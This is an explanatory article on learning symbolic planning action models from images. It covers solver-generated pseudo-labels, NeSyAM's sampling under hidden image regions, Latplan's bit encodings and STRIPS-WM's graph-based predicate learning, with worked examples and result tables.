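An integer linear program is the problem of finding whole numbers that make a weighted sum as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities. A person writes down the sum and the constraints, and a general-purpose solver searches for the best answer. If the unknowns can only be 0 or 1, the inequalities can express logic. For example, x ≤ y means "if x, then y", and x + y ≤ 1 means "not both". Xi and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi on what they call a mixed-integer linear program, a broader class in which some unknowns may be fractions. These problems can take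 extremely long to solve exactly, but a solver can stop early and return the best valid answer it has found.

The program has four groups of unknowns:

- hol[p, t] is 1 if proposition p is true at moment t;
- act[a, t] is 1 if action a happens at step t;
- pre, add and del, for each pair of schema and predicate, are 1 if the predicate is a precondition, add effect or delete effect of the schema;
- steppre[p, t], stepadd[p, t] and stepdel[p, t] are 1 if the action at step t requires, adds or deletes p.

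For a three-action Blocksworld trace, this gives 618 unknowns, plus 78 for the action model. When the program covers several traces, each has its own states and actions, but all share the 78 unknowns for the action model, so a role that explains one trace must also fit the others. Four such traces need 2,550 unknowns in total.

**The objective.** The solver looks for the valid answer closest to the networks' predictions. If a network gives a statement probability q, making that statement true adds 2q − 1 to the objective, and making it false adds nothing. Making a statement true therefore adds 0.8 if its probability is 0.9, nothing if it is 0.5, and −0.8 if it is 0.1. The more confident a prediction is, the more overturning it lowers the objective. The same rule applies to states, actions and the action model. Each precondition also adds λ, the weight that ROSAME uses to favor preconditions.

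**The constraints.** The solver must respect the rules of planning exactly, whereas the networks only pay a penalty for breaking them. The first and last states must match their labels, and exactly one action must happen at each step. The schemas must obey ROSAME's two restrictions:

pre + add ≤ 1 and del ≤ pre

Other inequalities connect the schemas to the individual steps. For example, if act[pickup(E), 1] is 1, then stepdel[on-table(E), 1] must equal the value of del for pickup(x) and on-table(x). Whatever an action requires must be true before it, whatever it adds must be true after it, and whatever it deletes must be false after it.

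Finally, nothing may change unless an action changes it. Planning researchers call this the frame axiom, and it takes two inequalities:

stepadd[p, t] ≥ hol[p, t+1] − hol[p, t]

stepdel[p, t] ≥ hol[p, t] − hol[p, t+1]

If p is false at moment t and true at the next, the right-hand side of the upper inequality is 1, so the action at step t must add p. If p stays the same, the right-hand side is 0 and the inequality has no effect. The lower inequality does the same for facts that become false. Together they exclude the empty model whenever a trace's first and last labels differ, because some action must account for the difference.

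A builder can also add anything already known for certain, such as part of the action model. In Blocksworld, for example, one could require every block to be in exactly one place:

hol[on-table(E), t] + hol[holding(E), t] + Σᵧ hol[on(E, y), t] = 1

With this constraint, the solver would have to choose one place for E even if the classifier found two equally likely.

### A two-step repair by hand

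Start from the same state, with A on B, D on C, and E on the table. The arm picks up E and stacks it on A. The learner has labels for the first and last states and one image, which shows the arm holding E. Suppose that the networks are correct and certain about everything except three points:

- the classifier gives on-table(E) a probability of 0.6 in the image, although E is in the arm;
- the action predictor gives 0.6 to unstack(E, A) and 0.4 to pickup(E) for the first step;
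- ROSAME gives on-table(x) a probability of 0.6 of being a prevail condition of pickup(x) and 0.4 of being a precondition that pickup deletes.

Taking the most probable option each time gives an impossible sequence. The action unstack(E, A) requires on(E, A), which the first label marks as false. Also, on-table(E) is true in the first label and false in the last, but no action removes it.

We can compare repairs by how much each one lowers the objective relative to that impossible sequence. Marking on-table(E) as false in the image lowers it by 0.2. Replacing unstack(E, A) with pickup(E) lowers it by 0.4, because the value of the chosen action drops from 0.2 to −0.2. Making pickup delete on-table(x) lowers it by another 0.2.

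The penalty for changing a role that ROSAME is certain about is much larger. With λ at 0.4, it is 1.6 for turning a "not involved" pair into a deleted precondition (one point each for pre and del, minus the bonus) and 2.4 for the reverse change.

| Explanation | Changes needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| pickup(E) takes E off the table | Action (0.4), fact in the image (0.2), role in pickup (0.2) | 0.8 |
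| pickup(E) leaves on-table(E) true and stack(E, A) deletes it | Action (0.4), new role in stack (1.6) | 2.0 |
| unstack(E, A) happens without E being on A, and stack(E, A) deletes on-table(E) | Lost role in unstack (2.4), new role in stack (1.6) | 4.0 |

Any other first action has a probability of zero, so choosing one would add a penalty of 1.2, not counting any further changes. The solver therefore returns the correct explanation in the top row.

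All three predictions have to change together, because correcting only one or two leaves the sequence impossible. Gradient descent can get stuck there. The solver can change all three at once because it uses the whole trace, including both labels.

### Training with the solver's answers

Xi and colleagues generate 2,000 traces per domain by choosing random possible actions, and set aside a tenth for testing. They train for 5,000 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. For the first 50 epochs the networks train alone, since the solver would otherwise start from nearly random predictions. After that, each epoch includes these steps:

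1. The program picks three or four training traces at random and collects the networks' current predictions for them.
2. The solver works on all of these traces together, with a limit of 60 seconds for three-action traces and up to 150 seconds for nine-action traces. If it runs out of time, the program uses the best valid answer so far, if there is one.
3. The program matches the solver's schema names to ROSAME's. No recorded action connects a name with an event, so pickup and putdown can come out swapped, as can stack and unstack or the two slots of either. For Blocksworld this makes 16 equivalent versions of the answer, and the program chooses the one closest to ROSAME's current schemas.
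4. The program turns the answer into pseudo-labels, which are training targets that a computer calculates instead of a person supplying them. The classifier gets a true-or-false target for every fact, the action predictor gets one action per step in place of the locally best action, and ROSAME gets one of the four roles for each pair.

In the example, the pseudo-labels would be "false" for on-table(E) in the image, pickup(E) for the first step, and "deleted precondition" for on-table(x) in pickup(x).

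*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a risk of pseudo-labels called confirmation bias, in which networks train on their own wrong predictions and reinforce them. The solver reduces this risk because its answers must obey the planning rules and match the two correct labels in each trace. But the objective keeps those answers close to the networks' predictions, so the solver can preserve a mistake that breaks no rule. The 2019 paper recommends including a minimum number of correctly labelled examples in every training batch. Here every trace has two labelled states, and the weight γ, set to 10, multiplies the applicability loss at the first step and the prediction loss at the last.

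A pseudo-label's weight also decays with age. After k epochs it is 0.99ᵏ, which falls to a half after about 69 epochs and to a hundredth after about 460. If the program picks the same trace again, new pseudo-labels replace the old ones. With 1,800 training traces and three or four picks per epoch, a trace is picked once every 450 to 600 epochs on average, so its old pseudo-labels have usually lost nearly all their weight by then. The decay suits the early stages of training, when answers are least reliable, but it also leaves only a minority of traces with pseudo-labels that have much influence at any time.

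### Results with and without the solver

Xi and colleagues used the same five domains and two image styles as in 2024. They compared the full method with the same networks trained without the solver. "Model errors" are the differences between the learned model and the human-written one, after renaming schemas and slots to make the two match as closely as possible. Each cell gives the result without the solver, then with it.

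| Test set | Actions per trace | Model errors | State accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grid | 3 | 10 → 0 | 89.22% → 97.81% | 13.67% → 85.33% |
| Gripper, grid | 9 | 6 → 0 | 86.22% → 100% | 7.60% → 100% |
| Logistics, grid | 9 | 0 → 0 | 99.93% → 99.89% | 99.67% → 99.56% |
| Blocksworld, drawn | 3 | 4 → 0 | 93.90% → 99.29% | 66.67% → 88.67% |
| Towers of Hanoi, drawn | 5 | 0 → 0 | 97.15% → 98.55% | 57.60% → 81.40% |
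| 8-puzzle, drawn | 5 | 0 → 0 | 99.90% → 99.77% | 97.40% → 92.60% |

With the solver, the method recovered every action model exactly, up to renaming. The gains were largest where the networks alone had failed. In Gripper, the action predictor went from almost always wrong to always right on the test traces. Where the networks had already found the correct model, the solver had mixed effects on the action predictor. It improved accuracy in Towers of Hanoi but lowered it by almost five percentage points in the 8-puzzle.

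A system can learn an exact action model without an accurate action predictor. In Towers of Hanoi, the networks alone learned a correct model while mislabelling more than 40% of actions. After training, a user can discard the action predictor and identify an action by checking which schema accounts for the change between two states. This only works if the classifier classifies both states correctly, and in grid Blocksworld it still misclassified about 0.8 facts per image, out of 36.

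The networks alone also did better on Towers of Hanoi and the 8-puzzle than ROSAME-I had in 2024, although ROSAME-I was given the actions. More data probably explains much of this, since the 2024 sets had far fewer traces and no labelled first states. The 2026 versions also use fewer propositions to describe the scenes, with 55 for Towers of Hanoi and 153 for the 8-puzzle.

It is hard to predict which domains need the solver. In the 2025 workshop version, Xi and colleagues found the reverse pattern for two of them: the networks alone learned Gripper perfectly but made six errors in Logistics. The setup was different, with seven-action traces, one fixed appearance for each object and the extra network that redrew the images. Chance may also have played a part, because both papers give one figure per setting and no spread across random starting points. Kikaj and colleagues reran ROSAME-I from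 several starting points, but not the 2026 method. A builder should repeat the training several times before deciding whether a domain needs the solver.

### Which predictions the solver should respect

Xi and colleagues also tested objectives that reward agreement with only some of the networks' predictions. In four of the six test sets, every version led to a correct model. Blocksworld was the exception:

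| Objective | Model errors, grid | Model errors, drawn | Action accuracy, grid | Action accuracy, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 10 | 4 | 13.67% | 66.67% |
| States only | 7 | 8 | 56.00% | 52.67% |
| States and actions | 6 | 6 | 60.00% | 63.00% |
| States, actions and action model | 0 | 0 | 85.33% | 88.67% |

On the drawn images, both reduced objectives did worse than using no solver, so logical consistency alone is not enough to make a pseudo-label useful.

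A likely reason is that the solver is given only three or four traces of three actions at a time. Many different sets of schemas can fit twelve or fewer actions. If none of the actions is an unstack, the solver has no evidence about that schema and may give it almost any roles. ROSAME's predictions reflect all 1,800 training traces, so including those predictions in the objective gives the solver evidence from beyond its own few traces.

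In the 2025 version, however, the full objective was not needed in Blocksworld. An objective with only states and actions also led to a correct model, and its action accuracy was slightly higher. Xi and colleagues say they do not yet have a principled way to balance the terms. The full objective is the safest starting point, since it is the only one that worked in every reported test.

### Trace length, solver time and other limits

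The longest traces had three actions in Blocksworld, five in Towers of Hanoi and the 8-puzzle, and nine in Gripper and Logistics. Xi and colleagues chose these lengths to fit the time they had. A nine-action Logistics trace has 4,428 unknowns besides the action model, about seven times as many as a three-action Blocksworld trace, and solving time can grow much faster than the number of unknowns. Training took about two to twenty hours per test set on one computer with a high-end graphics card. The solver was often slow in the early epochs but became much faster as the predictions improved.

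The method found the correct model at every trace length tested, but its role probabilities became less decisive as traces got longer. Action accuracy sometimes rose with trace length. In Towers of Hanoi, it went from 62.00% with three-action traces to 81.40% with five-action traces. Xi and colleagues suggest that longer traces give the networks more pseudo-labels.

Longer traces also give the solver more ways to be wrong. Suppose that, over four actions, the arm moves A from B to the table and E from the table to D. It could move either block first. Both orders satisfy every constraint and lead to the same final state, so only the images can show which one happened. If the classifier's probabilities are still close to 0.5, they have almost no weight in the objective. In the 2025 version, Xi and colleagues warn that the solver can return an answer that satisfies the constraints but doesn't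 reflect the images. With long traces, the solver may also reach the time limit before finding a valid answer, and that epoch then produces no new pseudo-labels.

Several signs can reveal these failures during training. If the prediction and applicability losses level off well above zero, the networks are probably stuck, because a correct solution would bring both close to zero. If the action predictor almost never chooses a schema, it may be assigning that schema's events to a similar one. Late in training, the solver should process newly chosen traces quickly, and its answers should match the networks' predictions. If they still differ, or if the solver keeps reaching its time limit, the learned schemas are not yet reliable.

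Labelling mistakes are another risk, which the tests did not cover because a simulator supplied every label. The solver must accept the first and last states exactly as given. If a person forgets to mark clear(D) as true in the first state but marks it in the last, the solver has to find an action that added it, even if that gives a schema a false effect. ROSAME would treat the same mistake as one error among many.

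The method also needs the right vocabulary in advance. Xi and colleagues call removing this requirement an important next step. Finally, the method assumes that no image is missing and that every image shows the whole state, so the tests do not cover sequences in which the arm hides a block, even in a single frame.

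## Learning when images are missing or partly hidden

A camera over a real table often misses part of the scene. Suppose a box in front of the camera hides one end of the table, and the arm carries out pickup(A), lifting block A out of the frame. The next image doesn't show A, but it would look the same if A were on the table behind the box. No classifier can therefore determine from that image alone whether the arm is holding A.

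When an image hides the gripper, the rest of the trace may show whether it is holding A. A learner that already knows that pickup adds holding can infer that it is from the preceding action, pickup(A). If the next action is stack(A, D), a learner that knows that stack requires holding can infer the same. If the trace ends after pickup(A), the labelled final state gives the answer directly. Early in training the learner knows neither schema, but it can learn both from other traces in which the gripper stays in view.

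Later images also help to fill in hidden facts that the actions did not change. *Learning Visual Planning Models from Partially Observed Images* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the 8-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide into an empty space. The top row is missing from two successive images, and at least two arrangements of the hidden tiles fit both images. If a third image shows tile 4 in the top right corner, and the move between the second and third images could not have put it there, tile 4 was already there in the second image.

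### What hidden facts can leave open

Some missing information can't be recovered from the rest of the data. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, studied symbolic traces in which some facts are masked. If a fact is masked in every state, no number of traces can show whether an action requires it. They also describe a case where a fact is false at first, masked after one action and true after the next. At least one of the two actions made it true, but the trace does not show which.

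The amount of data a learner needs therefore depends on how often it sees a fact both before and after an action. For one of their algorithms, Le and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires a number of traces proportional to 1/η, where η (eta) is a lower bound on that frequency. If each fact independently has a 50 per cent chance of being visible in each state, η is 0.25, and the guarantee requires four times as many traces as it would with complete states. A builder can estimate these frequencies before training, and should distrust any role that depends on a fact the camera rarely records both before and after the action.

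Other work on symbolic traces is also encouraging. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir, 2014) gives exact algorithms for some kinds of action, including STRIPS actions. Their running time grows polynomially with the number of steps and facts, provided that every fact is visible with some frequency. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) characterizes when a learner can recover an equivalent model from partial information about both states and actions, as long as the trace always includes selected arguments of each action. But all of this work provides the visible facts as symbols, which a learner that starts from images must also learn to extract.

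### Why reading each image separately goes wrong

ROSAME-I and its 2026 successor estimate each state from its own image. In general, the probability of the next state depends on both the previous state and the new image. In the 2026 paper, Xi and colleagues drop the previous state from the formula because they assume that the new image fully determines the new state. That assumption fails when the gripper is out of view.

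Hidden objects also distort the schemas that ROSAME learns. Suppose the gripper is visible after half of all pickups and hidden after the rest. The classifier gives holding(x) a probability of 1 when the gripper is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The correct schema predicts 1 every time, so it has a squared error of 0.25 on each hidden case. ROSAME can halve its average error by lowering the add probability to 0.75, midway between the classifier's two outputs. If the classifier instead classifies every hidden gripper as "not holding", the best add probability is 0.5, and chance largely determines which role the program writes out.

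The same reading is also the starting point for the next action, so one hidden gripper can distort the schemas of both actions. If holding(A) has a probability of 0.5 when stack(A, D) happens, this counts under the applicability loss as evidence that stack doesn't require holding.

Jin and colleagues' method, Recplan, uses a recurrent neural network to carry information forward from earlier images and actions. It needs a record of the actions and a map of the missing pixels. On three versions of the 8-puzzle, its plans were valid in 97 to 98 per cent of tests on average, against 65 to 76 per cent for two versions of Latplan. The comparison somewhat favours Recplan, because Latplan was built for complete images and searched with a cruder estimate of the distance to the goal. Jin and colleagues also tried filling in hidden pixels from the following image before training, but this made Recplan's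 predictions less accurate because the network learned from some wrong guesses.

Recplan doesn't produce an action model that a person can read, though. Its states are lists of unnamed bits, and its transition model is a neural network with no explicit preconditions or effects.

### How NeSyAM samples whole sequences

NeSyAM, published by Kikaj and colleagues in September 2026, keeps the readable schemas and ROSAME's four role probabilities. It treats a trace as a hidden Markov model, in which each state depends only on the previous state (and here, the recorded action), and each image depends only on the current state. The states are "hidden" because the learner observes them only through the images.

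The framework comes from De Smet, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models*, who combined hidden Markov models with logical rules and neural networks. In their image experiment people supplied the rules of the game, whereas NeSyAM has to learn the preconditions and effects. It has three trainable parts: a classifier for the first image, the role probabilities, and an emission model, which is a network that estimates how probable an image is in a given state. Training on a trace then works as follows:

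1. The classifier reads the first image, and the program draws a definite state from its probabilities, with every fact either true or false.
2. The program uses the role probabilities and the first recorded action to draw a definite next state. It repeats this to the end of the trace.
3. It draws several such sequences and scores each one by how probable it makes the later images and the labelled final state.
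4. Training adjusts the networks so that sequences with good scores become more likely.

Ordinary gradient descent can't pass through a random draw. But the program can compute the exact probability of each draw, so it can estimate the right adjustment by comparing the samples' scores.

Suppose one sampled sequence leaves on-table(A) true after pickup(A). The image at that step is hidden, so it can't be used to check the fact. If stack(A, D) doesn't change the fact either, it is still true at the next step, where the visible image shows A on top of D. The sequence gets a poor score, and training lowers the probability of the role that produced it. But stack might have removed the fact instead, as in the example from Le and colleagues. Ruling that out requires other traces in which the image between the two actions is visible.

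### The exact transition rule

Write p_N, p_A, p_P and p_D for the probabilities that a fact is not involved in an action, an add effect, a prevail condition, or a precondition that the action deletes. NeSyAM calculates the probability that the fact is true afterwards in one of two ways:

- if the fact is false now, p_A / (p_A + p_N);
- if the fact is true now, (p_N + p_P) / (p_N + p_P + p_D).

A fact that was false when a recorded action happened can't be a precondition of that action, so the first formula leaves out both precondition roles. The second formula leaves out "add effect" because NeSyAM doesn't allow an action to add a fact that is already true. Plain STRIPS does allow this, so the assumption fails in a domain where an action can switch on a lamp that is already on.

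Take the earlier example of on-table(A) and pickup(A), where p_N is 0.10, p_A and p_P are 0.05 each, p_D is 0.80, and the fact has a probability of 0.9 of being true beforehand. The two cases give

false now: 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.333

true now: 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.158

and the weighted average is

next = 0.9 × 0.158 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.175

ROSAME's relaxed rule gives 0.185. For a fact that is true now, it uses 0.20 instead of the exact rule's 0.158, because it includes the chance that the action adds the fact again. For a fact that is false now, it uses 0.05 instead of 0.333, because it counts the impossible cases, in which a precondition was false, as cases where the fact stays false. These differences have opposite signs and nearly cancel here, but with a current probability of 0.5, the relaxed rule would give 0.125 and the exact rule 0.246. NeSyAM draws definite states, so in practice it always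 uses one case or the other, and in this example the two rules differ little if the fact is true now and a lot if it is false.

The exact rule also has a weakness. When a fact is false, the precondition roles drop out of the formula, so it provides no evidence against them. ROSAME's applicability loss penalizes those roles directly.

### What the relaxed method leaves out

Kikaj and colleagues also analyse the two methods in terms of variational inference, a standard technique for cases in which calculating the exact probabilities of hidden states would take too much computation. The technique uses a simpler distribution instead and adjusts it to fit the data as closely as possible.

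In this analysis, ROSAME-I's losses roughly match those of a model that treats states at different moments as independent given the images, except for a penalty when neighbouring readings disagree. Two vague readings can agree and still be useless. ROSAME-I also has no emission model. Its classifier takes the images as input, and no loss measures whether a proposed sequence of states would have produced the images that follow.

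NeSyAM draws samples from a simpler distribution, its own forward prediction from the first image and the actions, so each state in a sample follows from the one before. Later images affect how a sequence is scored but not which states are drawn, so misreading the first image makes many samples start from the wrong state.

### Results with hidden regions

Kikaj and colleagues trained both methods on their versions of the six test sets, with three random starting points each. Both methods used the same kind of classifier and role networks. In one setting, the images were complete. In another, the researchers masked random regions of every image after the first. In the third, they masked the regions that the recorded action affected. The first image and the final label were always complete.

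The table gives the average number of correct roles among the pairs that have a real role in the correct model, with NeSyAM first and ROSAME-I second. The bottom row also includes the "not involved" pairs.

| Domain | Pairs | Complete images | Random regions hidden | Action regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grid | 18 | 18.00 / 18.00 | 18.00 / 7.67 | 18.00 / 10.33 |
| Gripper | 10 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 10.00 / 9.00 | 10.00 / 6.00 |
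| Logistics | 18 | 18.00 / 17.67 | 17.00 / 16.00 | 17.33 / 14.33 |
| Blocksworld, drawn | 18 | 18.00 / 18.00 | 18.00 / 9.00 | 18.00 / 14.67 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 6 | 6.00 / 4.33 | 6.00 / 4.33 | 6.00 / 4.67 |
| 8-puzzle | 20 | 20.00 / 19.00 | 19.33 / 15.33 | 20.00 / 18.00 |
| All real roles | 90 | 90.00 / 87.00 | 88.33 / 61.33 | 89.33 / 68.00 |
| All candidate roles | 191 | 118.33 / 183.33 | 124.67 / 107.67 | 113.67 / 127.00 |

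When parts of the images were hidden, NeSyAM lost fewer than two of the 90 real roles on average, while ROSAME-I lost 19 to 26. ROSAME-I's results also varied much more between runs. Kikaj and colleagues suggest that masking the action regions was the easier test because the mask's position shows which objects the action involved.

NeSyAM does much worse in the bottom row. Subtracting the real roles leaves 101 pairs that are not involved, and with complete images NeSyAM got only about 28 of these right, against 96 for ROSAME-I. More than half of the difference comes from the 8-puzzle. NeSyAM's near-perfect scores on the real roles are partly a result of how seldom it answers "not involved", since this means it seldom misses a real role. It still had to choose among the three real roles, and it almost always chose correctly. But a planner would have to use the whole model, in which extra preconditions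 rule out possible actions and extra effects produce wrong predictions. Kikaj and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the lack of evidence in successful traces about which facts an action didn't need.

The small gap on real roles with complete images also depends on the rerun, in which ROSAME-I missed three real roles on average, whereas it missed none in the 2024 results from Xi and colleagues. The much larger gap with hidden regions does not depend on this discrepancy.

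None of the settings removed a whole image, hid part of the first image, or left out an action. NeSyAM should in principle handle the removal of a whole image.

### Larger scenes and training time

With complete images, NeSyAM also performed better than ROSAME-I when there were more blocks. It found all 18 real roles at every size from five to eight blocks, while the number ROSAME-I found fell from 18 to 7.67. The table gives the scores over all 26 pairs and the training times.

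| Blocks | NeSyAM, correct of 26 | ROSAME-I, correct of 26 | NeSyAM, minutes | ROSAME-I, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.33 | 26.00 | 31 | 25 |
| 6 | 19.33 | 19.00 | 38 | 25 |
| 7 | 19.67 | 16.00 | 47 | 29 |
| 8 | 19.00 | 15.67 | 56 | 31 |

NeSyAM's training time grew by 78 per cent and ROSAME-I's by 26 per cent. Sampling fewer sequences can save some of that time. In five-block Blocksworld with the action regions hidden, two sequences were enough to find all 18 real roles in about 20 minutes. Using 256 took 49 minutes and did not improve the result. The correct roles had an average probability of only 67 to 70 per cent however many sequences were sampled, so a builder should look at the probabilities as well as the finished schemas.

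NeSyAM differs from ROSAME-I in its transition rule, its sampling and its emission model, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Exact rules and sampling are not always better. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) tests a method based on fuzzy logic, in which facts have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, against a version of the framework that underlies NeSyAM. On two grid games, the fuzzy method learned to recognize objects much more accurately. Both methods were given the complete rules and saw every image in full, so neither had to learn an action model or deal with a hidden block. For small scenes with complete images, ROSAME-I is the better starting point, since it trains faster and gets far more of the "not involved" pairs right.

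## Learning the predicates themselves from unlabelled images

ROSAME-I and NeSyAM need a person to list the predicates first. That is easy in Blocksworld, which has a standard list, but in a new setting nobody may know in advance which facts decide whether an action works. Other methods therefore invent the predicates during training, either from images or from the order of the actions. This takes much less preparation, but the predicates have names such as z36, and anyone who wants to check the model has to work out what those names mean.

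### How Latplan turns an image into bits

Latplan set the pattern for this work. It learns from pairs of images showing a scene just before and just after an action, with no labels for the action, the objects or any facts about the scene. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) describes the most complete version.

Latplan begins with an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of values, and the decoder redraws the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and redrawn images, so the list has to retain the information used to redraw them. Each value must also end up as 0 or 1. Gradient descent can't work with a hard switch between the two, so training starts with intermediate values and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. Each position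 in the finished list then serves as a proposition. One published example has 200 propositions, z0 to z199.

This training does not favour facts that a person would name. If the decoder can redraw a sliding-tile puzzle from 200 bits that each mix the positions of several tiles, the training loss is just as low as with one bit per tile and position.

### When one state produces different bits

If two images of the same state differ slightly in brightness, the encoder may turn them into slightly different lists. Asai and colleagues call this the symbol stability problem. It mostly affects bits that the decoder doesn't need, because no training signal holds them at one value. If ten such bits vary freely, a single state has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, encodings.

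A planner compares states bit by bit, so it treats these as 1,024 separate states. It may reach the arrangement shown in the goal image and fail to detect the match, because z17 is true in one list and false in the other. An action whose preconditions include z17 may also seem possible in one image of a state and impossible in another.

The usual training method for such an autoencoder treats true and false as equally likely by default, so it doesn't penalize an unneeded bit for being random. Latplan instead makes "false" the default. Training then penalizes a bit for being true unless this helps the decoder, so the unneeded bits settle at 0.

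### How Latplan finds actions and their effects

Latplan then sorts the transitions into actions. A second autoencoder receives the bits before and after a transition and summarizes the change as one label from a fixed set (fewer than 400 in the published example). Its decoder must reproduce the later bits from the label and the earlier bits, so the label only needs to convey what changed. Transitions with similar changes therefore tend to get the same label, and each label becomes an action.

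An ordinary neural decoder could make the effect of a label depend on the whole state in complicated ways, which STRIPS doesn't allow. Latplan prevents this by restricting the decoder's arithmetic. The decoder gives each bit a score, which is positive for true and negative for false, and an action can only add a fixed number to that score. Suppose a true bit has a score of 3 and a false bit has a score of −3:

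| Number the action adds | Bit was true | Bit was false | STRIPS effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11, true | 5, true | Add |
| −8 | −5, false | −11, false | Delete |
| 0 | 3, true | −3, false | None |

The program can read the add and delete effects directly from these numbers. No single number can both turn a true bit false and turn a false bit true, so an action that toggles something needs more than one label. This matters in LightsOut, one of the test puzzles, where pressing a button toggles nearby lamps.

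Preconditions come from a matching network that runs backwards, computing the earlier bits from the later bits and the label. If running action a1 backwards always makes z36 true, then z36 must have been true before a1, and the program writes it down as a precondition. The result is an ordinary PDDL file with entries like this one, shortened here:

```
(:action a1 :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (not (z16)) (z36) ...)
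  :effect (and (z60) (not (z87)) ...))
```

Action a1 is possible when z16 is false and z36 is true, and it makes z60 true and z87 false. The empty parameter list shows that the model is propositional.

The earliest version of Latplan wrote a separate action for every recorded transition, so it could not predict any others. The next could predict new transitions, but only with a neural network that a standard planner can't read. Later versions trained the bits and the actions together and then added the backward network for more accurate preconditions. Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on image versions of the 8-puzzle, the 15-puzzle, Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing game) and two forms of LightsOut. In one 15-puzzle example, the standard general-purpose planner Fast Downward found an optimal 14-step plan using a PDDL file that Latplan had learned from images, without a person defining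 the symbols.

The decoder can also redraw every state in a plan as an image, so a user can inspect the plan to some extent. The images show what the model predicts, but not which conditions led to the prediction.

Besides needing complete images and a fixed set of objects, Latplan accepts only a single, complete goal state. It also needs training pairs sampled evenly from the possible transitions, which can be hard to collect. Xi and colleagues note that a learned model doesn't carry over to a different visual style. A robot arm also can't carry out an action from a label such as a1 alone.

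### STRIPS-WM: from images to a graph

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) avoids that last difficulty by recording which command the robot carried out. Each training example consists of an image, an action number and the next image. Each number stands for one concrete action, so picking up the mug from place 1 and picking it up from place 2 have different numbers. The learner gets no label showing that both involve a mug.

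An encoder turns each image into a code of five or seven numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. A second network predicts the next code from the current code and the action. With this objective alone, the encoder could give every image the same code, which is another form of the empty model. To prevent this, a third network is trained to infer the action from the codes before and after it, which is impossible if the codes never change.

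Every code that occurs in the data becomes a node in a graph, and every recorded transition becomes an arrow labelled with its action number. A builder can check the graph without labelled images by looking for any node from which the same action leads to two different nodes. Such a node means the encoder has either merged two states or split one. Ajith and Chamzas used this check to choose among training runs.

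### Assigning predicates with a solver

The graph is already enough to search for a route between two known nodes, but it has no preconditions or effects. To find them, the program fixes a number of bits, m, and passes the graph to CP-SAT, a general-purpose constraint solver. The solver chooses m true-or-false values for every node and four lists for every action: the bits that must be true, the bits that must be false, the add effects and the delete effects. Three kinds of constraint connect them:

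- wherever the data contain an action, its preconditions hold;
- its effects turn the bits of the earlier node into those of the later node;
- where the data contain no example of an action at a node, at least one of its preconditions fails.

The last constraint treats missing actions as evidence that they were impossible. Recorded successes don't show when an action is impossible, so a model without any preconditions can fit all of them. But an action may be missing only because nobody tried it, so the solver can make exceptions.

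Many answers satisfy the constraints, so the solver ranks them by four criteria, using each one only to break ties on the criteria before it. It first minimizes mismatches with recorded transitions, then unrecorded actions that remain possible, then the number of effects, and finally the number of preconditions. Ajith and Chamzas gave the solver 300 seconds for each value of m and chose the smallest m that produced a compact model without mismatches.

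Finally, they trained a classifier to read the solver's bits from images. Given a start image and a goal image, the program reads the bits of both and searches for the shortest sequence of actions between them.

### What STRIPS-WM learned

Ajith and Chamzas tested three settings. One has three identical blocks in three stacks. The other two have a dinner table with seven places and five different objects, such as a mug and a banana. One of the dinner tables is simulated, and the other is shown in real photographs.

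| | Blocks | Simulated table | Real table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 5,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Action numbers | 18 | 70 | 64 |
| True states in the data | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Nodes in the learned graph | 16 | 101 | 111 |
| Distinct bit lists | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Bits per state | 9 | 35 | 35 |
| Unrecorded actions still possible | 0 | 9 | 13 |

The model reproduced every recorded transition in all three settings. The symbol stability problem appeared again on the real table, where the encoder split 71 states into 111 nodes. Here the solver repaired it by giving the same bits to nodes it could treat alike. This also improved planning, with the learned actions solving all of the real-table problems, compared with 93.5 per cent when searching the graph directly.

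Ajith and Chamzas tested planning on 200 sampled pairs of start and goal images at each distance, where distance is the number of actions in the shortest solution. STRIPS-WM solved every problem for the blocks and the real table, but its success rate on the simulated table fell at longer distances. The alternatives' success rates generally began to fall at shorter distances. Two of them planned with the neural network that predicts codes, without any preconditions. Another, Latent Space Roadmap, groups images into nodes and searches the resulting graph. It solved the blocks problems but was less reliable on the tables.

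Latplan did poorly in this comparison. When it had to find its own actions, it distinguished only two to four states in the blocks setting. Given the action numbers, its best version distinguished 13 of the 16 states and solved 67 of 600 problems. Ajith and Chamzas then passed its 13-state graph to their solver, which solved 113. Better actions therefore helped, but no solver can separate states that the encoder has merged. The test used a 2020 version of Latplan adapted by a competing team, so the figures may not show the best it can do.

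The missing-action evidence was essential. Without it, the solver gave the 101 nodes of the simulated table only two distinct bit lists, and every plan failed. Ajith and Chamzas then required at least 101 different lists, but the model still allowed 6,864 unrecorded actions and planned poorly.

### Preconditions that come from gaps in the data

The simulated table has 101 states and 70 actions, or 7,070 combinations. At least 6,864 of these are missing from the data, so at most 206 were recorded. Many more should be physically possible. If each place holds one object, an arm holding one of the five objects has three free places to put it, and an empty arm can pick up any of the five. Each state then allows at least three actions, which makes at least 303 in total. The learned model allows only the recorded actions and nine others, so it forbids dozens that the arm could carry out.

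In one example from Ajith and Chamzas, the model took 20 actions to rearrange a soup can, a peach and a mug, although four would have been enough. The shorter route passes through an arrangement that never occurred in the data. The data contain 101 of the 6,720 arrangements possible in the full setting under the same assumption, or about 1.5 per cent. The blocks data, by contrast, cover all 16 possible arrangements.

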